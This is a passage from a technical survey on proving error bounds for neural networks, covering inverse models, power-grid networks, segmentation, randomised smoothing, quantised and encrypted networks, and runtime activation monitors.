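Searching all the boxes took 1.04 seconds per image. Using the proved error bound to narrow the search cut this to 0.04 seconds. For example, if the network estimates an offset of 10 units, and its error on a legal image cannot exceed 12.66, the true offset must lie between −2.66 and 22.66, so the system can ignore tiles outside that range. In a test with 500 images of each kind, the check accepted every legal image and flagged every image with added pixel noise and every image of a wider road with a double centre line.

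An image can pass the check without being legal, because the boxes also contain some images that aren't legal. The check also doesn't detect how an image was produced, so if someone held a printed picture of the road in front of the camera, the image might pass, but the bound would not apply to the camera's actual position.

### Inverse models without a grid

The road network is an inverse model, which works back from a measurement to the state that caused it. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) puts the forward model and the network into one mixed-integer problem. The forward model turns a state into a measurement, the network estimates the state from that measurement, and the solver looks for the largest difference between the state and the estimate. Each estimate is compared with the state that produced its measurement, so the mismatch of step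 5 disappears, and the method needs no grid.

Squares, roots and sines don't fit into such a problem, so Sidrane and colleagues enclose each one between upper and lower bounds made of straight line segments. The enclosure allows slightly more measurements than the true model does, so the solver's maximum can be too high but never too low.

One small example is a robot that estimates its position in a room from its distances to two beacons. Two runs of the solver, one per coordinate, gave maximum errors of 3.95 and 3.96 feet over the whole area. These maximums hold if the noise in each distance stays within three standard deviations, which happens in 99.46% of cases.

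The larger example is an aircraft fuel gauge. A network estimates the mass of fuel from nine pressure sensors and three acceleration readings, while the aircraft may be rolling and pitching. No formula was available for the height of the fuel at each sensor, only a lookup table computed from a design model of the tank, so the researchers had to use a grid again and solve a separate problem for each of its 7,488 cells. This took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores. The worst error was about 15%, and in most cells the maximum was between 5% and 10%.

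To see how much of the proved error bounds came from the enclosure, they ran the solver's worst inputs through the true forward model and the network. The errors were close to the proved bounds, so the bounds are tight. Testing 63,000 random samples for each band of fuel mass found much smaller errors, probably because the noise alone has 12 dimensions.

The noise limits deserve more attention than the 15%. The probability that twelve independent readings all stay within three standard deviations is 0.9973¹², or 96.81%. The other 3% of measurements have no error bound. Sidrane and colleagues mention one failure per billion hours as a typical aviation target. To leave out only one measurement in a billion, the limits would have to be about 6.5 standard deviations. Wider limits would increase the error bound, and the noise would have to follow the assumed distribution that far from its mean,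 which is hard to confirm from data.

### Power grids: lowering the bound during training

The largest power grid studied by Giraud and colleagues has 503 loads, each with an active and a reactive demand, so the neural network has about a thousand inputs. Dividing the input range into tiles is infeasible with that many inputs, so Giraud and colleagues let every demand vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and use α,β-CROWN to bound the worst violation over that entire range.

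In one design, the network predicts generator settings and a conventional solver computes the rest. A verifier can bound the settings but can't analyze the solver's repeated steps, so it has no proven bounds on the line flows. In the other design, the network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give the currents, line flows and generator outputs, so a verifier can check every operating limit.

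Training adds a penalty on the violations that CROWN cannot rule out. The main difficulty is that power is a product of voltage and current. If x ≥ x_L and y ≥ y_L, then (x − x_L)(y − y_L) ≥ 0, which rearranges to a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ x_L·y + y_L·x − x_L·y_L.

Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure, which is tighter when the ranges of x and y are narrower. Training therefore starts with the data and ordinary penalties. It adds worst-case penalties on voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data, and on generator power after 300.

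The table gives the proved worst violations for the networks that predict voltages, without and with the new penalty. The last column shows how close the cost of the proposed settings is to that of the conventional solution, averaged over 5,000 test cases.

| Grid | Generator active power | Voltage | Line flow | Cost score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 97.2% → 97.2% |
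| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 99.9% → 98.8% |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 97.8% → 95.8% |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 97.4% → 98.8% |

For the networks that propose generator settings, the bound on active power fell by roughly 45% to 90%, and the cost score did not change.

The penalty adds little cost, but it worsens other measures. On the largest grid, the score for matching the demand at each individual load fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Training the voltage networks also took 12% to 42% longer.

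Most of the drop from 3,820 to 4.66 probably comes from tighter proofs rather than a safer network. The largest generator violation found in tests was 0.75 before and 0.76 after. On all four grids, the new bound for every limit is at least as large as the largest violation that tests had found in the old network. The true worst case may have fallen, but these figures don't establish it. The operator does gain a usable guarantee, since a bound of 3,820 excludes almost nothing.

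The penalty averages the worst violations over all components of a kind, which is odd for a method aimed at the worst case. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator limits ended up with a bound below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator kept a bound of 10.83%. Operators can cut a generator's proposed setting back to its limit, but they have no such direct control over voltages. A voltage bound of 0.35 still allows an excess of 35% of the nominal value, which Giraud and colleagues accept may be too much for widespread use.

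### What a whole-range proof assumes

All these proofs depend on a model of how inputs arise. Yang and Rinard's road has no other cars, shadows or bends, so the proof doesn't cover images that contain them. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) handles more realistic scenes, which are learned from photographs and consist of up to 750,000 coloured, translucent blobs. Its program computes the darkest and brightest values that each pixel can take over a continuous range of camera positions and directions. Step 3 of Tiler needs these values. But the guarantee covers only the learned scene, so the bounds don't account for a pedestrian who wasn't in the photographs.

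Some researchers design the estimator around the camera model from the start. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses a grid of camera poses and Lipschitz constants to cover the poses between grid points. It applies to scenes that contain only the target object. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) produces a separate guarantee for each image. It encloses all the images that a set of candidate poses could produce, then uses the actual image to narrow down the candidates.

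Tiling also needs a state with few dimensions. The road images have 1,024 pixels, but they depend on only two variables. With more variables, the number of tiles would grow as quickly as the number of points in a test grid. The power-grid proofs avoid this growth by bounding the whole range at once, which produces the loose bounds described above.

Finally, the check requires bounds on the reference's output. These are easiest to get when the reference is a formula. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* used a network with 4.2 million parameters as the reference for a copy with 67,000, so the verifier had to bound the outputs of both. The check took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes, for a tolerance of 0.6 and a system with only three variables. If the reference is the solution of an optimisation problem, bounds on the best achievable value may be available. *Fast and Certified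 Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) computed such bounds for a simplified power-flow problem on grids of up to 8,316 buses, with an average gap below 4% on the small ones. If the only reference is a set of labels that people gave to individual examples, step 2 of Tiler has no range to start from, and the proofs cover only regions around those examples.

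## Many outputs at once

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image by computing a score for each class and picking the highest. These scores are the network's outputs, and a street photograph of 720 × 960 pixels with 12 classes has 8,294,400 of them. A requirement on such a network usually has to hold for all the outputs together, because labeling the sky correctly doesn't make up for missing a pedestrian.

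If each output has a proven error bound that holds for every allowed input, then all the bounds hold at once. The number of outputs therefore affects only how much computation the proof takes. Statistical guarantees, however, may each fail with a small probability, and over millions of outputs the probability that at least one fails can become large.

### The union bound

If output k exceeds its tolerance on a random input with probability pₖ, the probability that at least one of n outputs does so is at most

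p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This is the union bound. A chest X-ray of 512 × 512 pixels with one score per pixel has 262,144 outputs. To keep the joint failure probability at 5% or less, each pixel may fail with probability at most 0.05/262,144, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, it takes about 16 million random tests without a failure to show this for one pixel with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident about all the pixels at once, the tester must also divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them, which raises the number to about 81 million. (Each run of the network tests every pixel, so the number doesn't have to be multiplied by 262,144 as well.)

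The union bound is more pessimistic when failures overlap more. If every pixel fails on the same millionth of the inputs, the probability that at least one pixel fails is one in a million, but the union bound gives 26%. The bound is exact if no two pixels ever fail on the same input. Neighbouring pixels often fail together, so the true probability is probably much lower than the bound, but testers can't assume that without measuring it.

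### One score per sample

The way to measure it is to judge each output image as a whole. For each random input, the tester divides every error eₖ by its tolerance εₖ and keeps only the largest result:

R = max over k of |eₖ| / εₖ.

R is the maximum norm of the errors after each output's error is divided by its tolerance. It is at most 1 exactly when every output is within its tolerance, so a test only has to count how often R exceeds 1. If 59 random inputs all give R ≤ 1, the joint failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Testing the pixels separately took 81 million runs to establish the same bound.

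The score doesn't show how many pixels exceeded their tolerance. A score of 1.4 could mean that one pixel exceeded its tolerance by 40% or that 100,000 did. A single unreliable pixel can also make an otherwise perfect image fail.

The same score works for predictions over time. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), the score is the largest scaled error over all coordinates and time steps, so each trajectory has a single score.

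### Conformal inference

Often nobody has fixed the tolerances in advance, and the question is how far the outputs can move. Conformal inference answers it with a range for each output. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use it as follows:

1. Draw some inputs and run the network. For each output k, record the average cₖ and the largest distance τₖ from that average.
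2. Draw m new inputs from the distribution of interest. Give each one the score R = max |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ, where yₖ is the network's k-th output. These are the calibration scores.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose a rank ℓ. The score at that rank, R_ℓ, is the threshold.
4. Give each output the range from cₖ − τₖR_ℓ to cₖ + τₖR_ℓ.

For example, suppose a network has two outputs with scales τ₁ = 0.5 and τ₂ = 2. A calibration input that moves them by 0.4 and 2.2 has ratios of 0.8 and 1.1, so its score is the larger of the two, 1.1. If the threshold is 1.2, the ranges are c₁ ± 0.6 and c₂ ± 2.4. Step 2 needs new inputs because the scales were set to fit the old ones, which therefore never score above 1.

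The result comes with two percentages. Coverage is the probability that all the outputs for a new random input lie within their ranges. Confidence is the probability that the calibration inputs were representative enough for the stated coverage to hold.

To see how they are related, consider the inputs with the highest scores, which together have a probability of ε. The coverage can fall short of 1 − ε only if at most m − ℓ of the calibration inputs came from this group. The probability of that is

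Σ C(m, j) · εʲ · (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to m − ℓ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from m. Hashemi and colleagues mostly use m = 8,000, ℓ = 7,999 and ε = 0.001. On average, 8 of the 8,000 inputs should come from the extreme group, and the probability of getting at most one is 0.3%. The coverage is therefore at least 99.9% with 99.7% confidence.

The rank ℓ can be set to m, which uses the largest score and needs only about 5,800 inputs for the same two percentages. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, from Wilks (1942), to check regions of inputs. With the largest score, however, a single extreme sample can widen every range. A lower rank avoids this but needs more samples.

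None of this depends on the network's architecture or on the shape of its output distribution. In one check, Hashemi and colleagues calibrated ranges for a network with 60 hidden layers and two outputs, using 200,000 inputs. Of a million new outputs, 13 fell outside the ranges, fewer than the 100 the guarantee allowed.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

As with any random testing, the ranges hold only for the distribution the samples came from, so they may not hold for inputs an adversary chooses.

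The gap can be very wide when there are many inputs. Suppose an attacker can darken 41,471 pixels in three colour channels, and so controls 124,413 numbers between 0 and 1, and one of the network's outputs is the average of those numbers. If the calibration inputs are uniformly random, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.0008, so 8,000 samples will almost certainly all lie between 0.495 and 0.505. But the attacker can push the output to 0 or 1. The calibrated range therefore covers about 1% of what the attacker can reach, even though its stated coverage of 99.9% is correct.

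Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, show what it would take to find the whole set of possible outcomes. They study systems that change over time and ask where the state can end up after a time T. In the hardest cases, locating every part of that set to within a distance r takes at least

(R/r)ⁿ · e^(nLT) · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

random samples. Here n is the number of state variables, R is the size of the starting set, e^(LT) limits how much the system can stretch distances, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With R/r = 10, δ = 5% and almost no stretching, this is 11 million samples for ten variables and 110 trillion for twenty. In their experiments, picking the starting points adversarially reduced the number of samples needed, but not how quickly it grew with the dimension.

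### Boxes and better shapes

A separate range for each output describes a box, which ignores any connection between the outputs. At some pixel, let the two highest scores be

road = 2 + s + 0.1d and pavement = 1 + s − 0.1d,

where s and d each vary between −1 and 1. The variable s could be the brightness of the scene, which raises and lowers both scores together. The road score ranges from 0.9 to 3.1 and the pavement score from −0.1 to 2.1. These ranges overlap, so the box includes a road score of 0.9 with a pavement score of 2.1, and the label looks uncertain. But the difference between the scores is 1 + 0.2d, so road always leads by at least 0.8. The real outputs lie in a narrow slanted strip with an area of 0.8, and the box around it has an area of 4.84.

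One remedy is to bound the relevant quantity directly, here the difference between the two class scores. Adding this difference to the list in step 2, with its own average and scale, does not reduce coverage because each input still gets a single score. With 12 classes, there are 11 differences per pixel.

Another remedy is to use a more flexible shape, such as the star sets in the verifier NNV. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) defines a star set by a centre c, a list of vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a condition on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. The set contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy the condition. The strip above is a star set with centre (2, 1), vectors (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1), and coefficients between −1 and 1.

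Convex shapes such as this one are still loose if the outputs form two separate clusters, since a convex shape that contains both also contains everything between them. Hybrid zonotopes can represent separate pieces because some of their coefficients may take only two values. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) found that, on handwritten digits, hybrid zonotopes gave smaller output sets than α-CROWN and verified at least as many images, but α-CROWN was faster.

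### Calibrating segmentation networks

For networks with millions of outputs, Hashemi and colleagues approximate the network f with a surrogate g whose outputs are certain to stay in a known convex set. They then use conformal inference to calibrate a box for the error f − g. Enlarging the convex set by this box in every direction gives a set that contains the network's output with the stated coverage and confidence. The errors are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the box is small.

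Their earlier paper, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, used a small trained network or a linear model as the surrogate. The newer method uses the original network followed by a clipping block. To build the block, the method runs the network on up to 4,000 random inputs and takes the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For any new input, the block moves the network's output to the nearest point of the hull, or leaves it alone if it is already inside. The surrogate's outputs therefore always lie in the hull, without the need to train or verify a second network.

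Finding the nearest point is too slow when the outputs have millions of coordinates, so the method first compresses them to the few directions in which the samples vary most. It counts whatever the compression loses as part of the error.

The last step loses some of the advantage, because Hashemi and colleagues reduce the enlarged set to a range for each score. They call a pixel robust if the lowest value for its original class is above the highest value for every other class. They would label the road pixel in the example "unknown", although the strip is enough to determine whether it is robust. Comparing the differences between scores would avoid this with little extra computation, because the smallest difference over a convex hull always occurs at one of the sampled outputs.

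They tested four networks:

| Images | Parameters | Outputs | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (retinal scans) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The Cityscapes test used the plain box and only 921 calibration inputs. On the other three sets, the perturbations either changed the whole image slightly or darkened randomly chosen bright pixels by varying amounts, down to black. The measure of success was the share of robust pixels, averaged over 200 images. (A robust pixel keeps the label that the network gave it in the original image, which may be wrong.)

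Ranges that are too wide cause robust pixels to be counted as unknown, which lowers the certified share. On one CamVid image with 41,471 darkened pixels, the outputs of a million random samples spanned 53% of the total width of the calibrated ranges. About 3 in a million samples fell outside the ranges, while the guarantee allows 1,000 in a million. The ranges were therefore wider than necessary, but by less than a factor of two, which is good for eight million outputs.

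Each calibration covers a single image, and a car could not run a new one for every camera frame. A guarantee that holds for many images at once would also need a union bound again. With 99.7% confidence for each of the 200 calibrations, the expected number that fall short of the stated coverage is about 0.6.

### Guarantees against an attacker

Deterministic verification would cover deliberately chosen perturbations as well as random ones. *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks* (2021) extended it to segmentation, including the layers that enlarge an image. But when Hashemi and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN and NNV on their X-ray, retina and CamVid networks, both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB.

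Randomised smoothing gets around this by changing the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and gives each pixel its most frequent label. If that label has a probability above τ, no change to the image with a Euclidean length of up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. This holds for changes that an attacker chooses, but only for the smoothed network, which needs a hundred or more runs per image whenever someone uses it.

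Each label's probability has to be estimated from samples, so the chance of a mistake again builds up across many outputs. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, test each pixel separately and let the network abstain where the evidence is too weak, mostly along the borders between objects. They allow a 0.1% chance of any mistake in the whole image. The union bound would limit the chance of a mistake to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each of the 2,097,152 pixels in a Cityscapes image. A pixel would then need the same label in at least 98 of 100 noisy runs, compared with just under 90 without the correction. Fischer and colleagues use Holm's correction, which is slightly more lenient. It sorts the pixels by strength of evidence and relaxes the limit a little after each one that passes.

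The number of runs also has to increase with τ. A label with a 95% chance of appearing in each run still has a 0.6% chance of appearing in all 100, so getting the same label in all 100 runs could not certify a pixel at τ = 0.95. The experiments used 500 runs for that setting.

| Cityscapes, 100 images | Radius R | Certified accuracy | Abstentions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter scale, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 84% | 7% | 70 s |
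| Quarter scale, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.95 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 229 s |
| Full scale, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 s |
| Full scale, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 92 s |

An ordinary network reached 97% at full scale in half a second, without any guarantee. The radius of 0.17 is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to that radius can change one colour value by 43 of its 255 steps, or all 6.3 million values by less than a fiftieth of a step each. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by using a coarser label, such as "vehicle", where the network's predictions vary between finer ones.

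Hashemi and colleagues report much tighter results than smoothing methods on Cityscapes, but the guarantees differ. Theirs can fail for up to 1% of random perturbations and doesn't cover deliberately chosen ones, though it applies to the original network rather than a smoothed version.

The fastest method builds a limit on output change into the network. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) train segmentation networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, so an image change of length ε moves the whole list of outputs by at most Lε. If a pixel's best score leads by M, its label can change only if the outputs move by at least M/√2. The image must therefore change by at least M/(√2·L), which is the pixel's own radius.

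Because all pixels share the attacker's budget, the joint guarantee can be much stronger than the separate ones. An attacker with budget ε can change the labels of a group of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². If the budget is 1 and every pixel has a radius of 0.1, no single label is guaranteed, but the attacker can change at most 1/0.01 = 100 of them. In an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, at least 99.99% of the labels stay the same. When the radii differ, one finds the worst case by adding up their squares, starting with the smallest, and stopping before the total exceeds ε².

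Massena and colleagues compute such certificates in under 0.1 seconds for an image of this size, about 600 times faster than smoothing. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can move the outputs in any direction. It also bounds how many labels can change but doesn't identify which ones. One can run it on a chosen group of pixels instead, but if a distant pedestrian occupies 100 pixels, the budget in the example is enough to change them all.

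## Setting tolerances for internal values

The requirements so far limit the error in a network's outputs. Engineers sometimes need limits on the activations too, for example when they store activations with fewer digits, replace a ReLU with a function that suits special hardware, or monitor a running network for unusual behaviour. These limits are hard to set because activations usually have no reference values. A photograph has a correct label, but nobody can look up the correct value of the 37th activation in the third layer. Training scores only the outputs, and a network can produce the same outputs with many different activations.

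### Rescaling a neuron

Take one neuron, meaning a weighted sum together with its ReLU. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). If we multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, its activation becomes c times as large and no output changes. Doing this with c = 1,000 to the first neuron of the running example gives

f(x) = ReLU(1000x)/1000 + ReLU(−x),

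which is still |x|. Before the change, an error of 0.1 in this activation moved the output by 0.1. Now it moves the output by 0.0001. A rule that every activation must be accurate to within 0.1 is therefore strict for one version of the network and lax for the other, although both compute the same function. Rescaling leaves the product of an activation's error and its outgoing weight unchanged, so a tolerance for an activation has to come from its effect on the output.

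### From an activation to the output

Suppose an output is a weighted sum of activations, Σ wᵢaᵢ, and activation i is off by at most τᵢ. The output is then off by at most

Σ |wᵢ| · τᵢ,

which happens when every error has the same sign as its weight. With 4,096 activations, each off by 0.001, and weights of size 0.05, the worst shift is 4,096 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.205. If the signs of the errors are random and independent, most of them cancel, and a typical shift is √4,096 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about 0.003.

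The right tolerance depends on where the errors come from. If the errors were independent, all 4,096 signs would match by chance about once in 10¹²³³ tries. But the errors depend on the same input, so they need not be independent, and someone who chooses the input can look for one that pushes many of them in the same direction. To guarantee an output error of at most 0.01, each activation in this example must be accurate to within about 0.00005.

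Errors in earlier layers pass through more weights and ReLUs on their way to the output. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so if eₗ₋₁ lists the largest errors in layer l − 1, the errors in the next layer are at most

eₗ = |Wₗ| · eₗ₋₁ + rₗ,

where |Wₗ| contains the absolute values of the weights and rₗ is any new error that the layer adds, such as rounding.

This bound is sound, but it becomes loose within a few layers. If each neuron has 256 inputs with weights of 1/16 or −1/16, the worst-case factor per layer is 256/16 = 16, and over six layers it is 16⁶, or about 17 million. With random signs the factor per layer is √256/16 = 1, so the error need not grow. The worst-case factor is calculated by assuming that the incoming errors match the weight signs of every neuron in every layer, but errors that match one neuron's signs usually don't match its neighbours' signs.

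### Error budgets

Bounding each error's effect on the output directly gives a better bound than multiplying the worst cases of separate layers. Let Lᵢ be a limit on how much the output can change per unit of error in activation i. If each activation i is off by at most εᵢ, the output error is at most Σ Lᵢεᵢ. This sum must stay within the output tolerance, so allowing more error in one activation leaves less for the others.

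*Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Manino, Magri and colleagues, 2023) uses such a budget for networks that run on encrypted data. A client encrypts the input, a server runs the network on the encrypted input, and only the client can decrypt the result. The encryption allows addition and multiplication but not the comparison in a ReLU, so a polynomial has to replace the ReLU. A higher-degree polynomial is more accurate but takes longer to compute.

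Their method, LiGAR, looks for the cheapest set of polynomials that keeps the output within its tolerance. It estimates the degree needed for an error of εᵢ as Cᵢ/εᵢ, where Cᵢ is the error of the best straight line over the range of that ReLU's input. For a range from −1 to 1, Cᵢ is 1/4. Apart from an upper limit on each error, the total degree is smallest when

εᵢ is proportional to √(Cᵢ/Lᵢ).

Suppose two ReLUs have the same C, their sensitivities are L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 100, and the output tolerance is 0.011. The rule allows them errors of 0.001 and 0.0001, which require a total of 11,000C. Allowing both the same error would require about 18,400C, and so would giving each half of the output tolerance.

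The allowed errors depend on the ranges and sensitivities, which in turn depend on the errors allowed in other layers. LiGAR therefore starts with a generous limit on every error, computes the ranges forward and the sensitivities backward, allocates the error budget, tightens the limits and repeats. It converges after 20 to 30 rounds.

Manino and his co-authors tested it on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, using regions around 1,000 training images and an output tolerance of 0.01. The largest errors they observed were 14 to 2,000 times smaller than the tolerance. However, they did not test the encrypted network itself, because existing software could not compute its polynomials stably. They added errors to the ordinary ReLUs instead. Larger regions also left fewer stable ReLUs, which need no polynomial. On the unperturbed images, 568 of the 1,536 ReLUs were stable,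 but only 24 were when each pixel could change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none were at 0.1. Manino and colleagues consider such conservative results a major obstacle to using worst-case methods for encrypted networks.

### Tracking the difference between two networks

Activations do have a reference when the network is a modified copy of another one, for example with rounded weights or with some weights set to zero. Each activation in the copy then has a counterpart in the original. Let a and a′ be the activations of one layer in the original and the copy, and let Δ = a′ − a. Before the next ReLU, the two networks differ by

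W′Δ + (W′ − W)a + (b′ − b).

The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the other two add the effect of the changed weights and biases. After the ReLU, the difference lies between zero and its previous value.

Suppose a copy of the running example has a first weight of 1.01 instead of 1. The inputs to the first ReLU differ by 0.01x, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the other neuron is unchanged. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.01, which is also the true maximum. Bounding the networks separately gives output ranges of 0 to 1 for the original and 0 to 1.01 for the copy, and subtracting these gives a range of −1 to 1.01 for the difference. Even for two identical networks, this method gives −1 to 1, while calculating the difference layer by layer gives exactly zero.

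*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this way of pairing neurons and analysing both networks together, known as differential verification. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, improved it in two ways. They bounded the difference after each ReLU with sloping planes instead of constants, and they gave some uncertain differences a variable of their own, so that errors could cancel in later layers. Their worked example compares a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons with a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers:

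| Method | Proved range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with extra variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Differential verification needs the neurons of the two networks to correspond. If the copy in the running example is the original with its first neuron rescaled by 10, the two networks' outputs never differ, but the simple calculation gives a range from −1.8 to 0.9 for the difference. Plain subtraction gives a narrower range, from −1 to 1. The method therefore suits a network and its compressed version, but not two independently trained networks.

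*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to zonotopes. In theory, proving that two ReLU networks agree to within ε is about as hard as verifying one network, but the paper's tool, VeryDiff, had median speedups of more than 10× in eight of nine comparisons. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends the approach to two runs of the same network on different inputs.

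Tracking differences between the networks doesn't help when they are only required to choose the same label. Where the original's two best scores are nearly equal, a tiny difference can reverse them, so even a tight bound doesn't guarantee the same label. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original gives its chosen class a probability of at least δ. That class's score then exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.2 for δ = 90%, so the label cannot change if each score differs by at most 1 between the networks. VeryDiff proved more than four times as many requirements of this kind as α,β-CROWN.

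### Rounded weights and activations

Chips in phones and cars often round the activations as well as the weights. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) verifies networks with both kinds of rounding. In its 8-bit networks, each activation is a multiple of 1/64 between 0 and about 4, so rounding adds an error of up to 1/128 at every hidden neuron. With 4 bits, the steps are 1/4 and the error is up to 1/8.

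QEBVerif first tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer, including rounding errors, and reports a proof if the final range is within the tolerance. Otherwise, a second stage makes the method complete by encoding both networks as one mixed-integer problem and having a solver look for an input where the difference exceeds the tolerance.

The main test had 2,700 tasks, on one ACAS Xu network and four digit classifiers with up to 670,000 parameters. The rounded versions used 4 to 10 bits, the input regions were small, and each task had a one-hour limit. The first stage alone proved 60.19% of the requirements. The first stage and the solver together settled 85.67%, by proof or counterexample. Also giving the solver the difference ranges of the hidden neurons raised the share to 88.59%, or 79 more tasks. Internal bounds can therefore speed up a proof about the output, even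 when they aren't needed for anything else.

A fifth digit classifier, with 4 million parameters, was too large for the second stage. At 8 bits, the first stage proved 27 of 150 requirements on it, while subtraction proved none. The average width of the difference range was 6.2 with the first stage and 226.1 with subtraction.

Coarse rounding can reverse this advantage. On the smallest ACAS Xu regions, the sharper version of the difference analysis proved 24 of 25 requirements at 8 bits, while subtraction proved none. At 4 bits, subtraction proved 15 and the sharper version proved none. Zhang and colleagues explain that large rounding errors build up from layer to layer in the difference analysis, while the separate bounds used in subtraction benefit from the fixed upper limit on every rounded activation.

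### Encrypted networks and broken ranges

In encrypted networks that replace ReLU with a polynomial, keeping an activation within range can matter more than its exact value. A polynomial that closely approximates ReLU between −3 and 3 diverges outside that interval. A single out-of-range activation can cause errors that grow until the values exceed what the encryption can represent and the result cannot be recovered. The server cannot detect this because all its values are encrypted.

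Designers usually take the ranges for internal values from sample data, and some double them for safety. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) tested sampled ranges on several networks. For a digit classifier with ranges taken from one collection of handwritten digits, 5.18% of the digits in another collection produced values outside those ranges. A gradient search over small rotations, shifts and noise raised this to 12.3%. For a larger photo classifier, no unmodified new photograph produced values outside the ranges, so ordinary testing would have missed the weakness, but the search found a damaging change for 46.7% of the photographs.

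To fix this, they prove the ranges while building the network. Working forward through the layers, they use α-CROWN to prove a range for the input of each activation function, allowing for the errors of all earlier polynomials. They then fit a polynomial to that range and bound its error. No allowed input to the network can push these internal values outside their ranges. Finally, they extend VeryDiff to bound the difference between the outputs of the original network and the polynomial network.

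They also compared ReLU with GELU, a similar function without the corner, which polynomials can fit much more accurately:

| Network | Sampled outputs (GELU) | Proved error, ReLU | Proved error, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit data, 2 hidden layers | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.000004 |
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | −18.9 to 25.0 | 2.93 | 0.0003 |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | −40.3 to 16.7 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
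| Photographs, smaller network | −13.9 to 17.2 | 49.08 | 0.93 |
| Photographs, larger network | −14.7 to 20.3 | 111.40 | 18.64 |

For the small GELU networks, the proved error bound is negligible compared with the outputs. For the larger photo classifier, it is about as large as the outputs, so the proof rules out a breakdown but gives almost no information about accuracy. In tests, that network's accuracy fell only from 77.3% to 75.1% with polynomials of degree 247. With polynomials of degree 119, which take less computation, it fell to 65.2%, so some of the error that the bound allows does occur in practice. The bounds leave out the random noise that the encryption adds, which Kern and colleagues measured but did not bound.

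### Checking ranges while the network runs

When proved ranges are unavailable or too wide, developers can record the activation values that a network produces on the training inputs and raise an alarm when a new input produces values outside those recorded. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) built such a monitor to detect inputs from classes absent from the training data. It runs the training inputs through the trained network and records the activations of a layer near the output. For each class, it finds the smallest and largest value of every activation among the correctly classified inputs, and these ranges form a box. When the network assigns a new input to a class, the monitor accepts the answer only if the activations lie inside that class's box.

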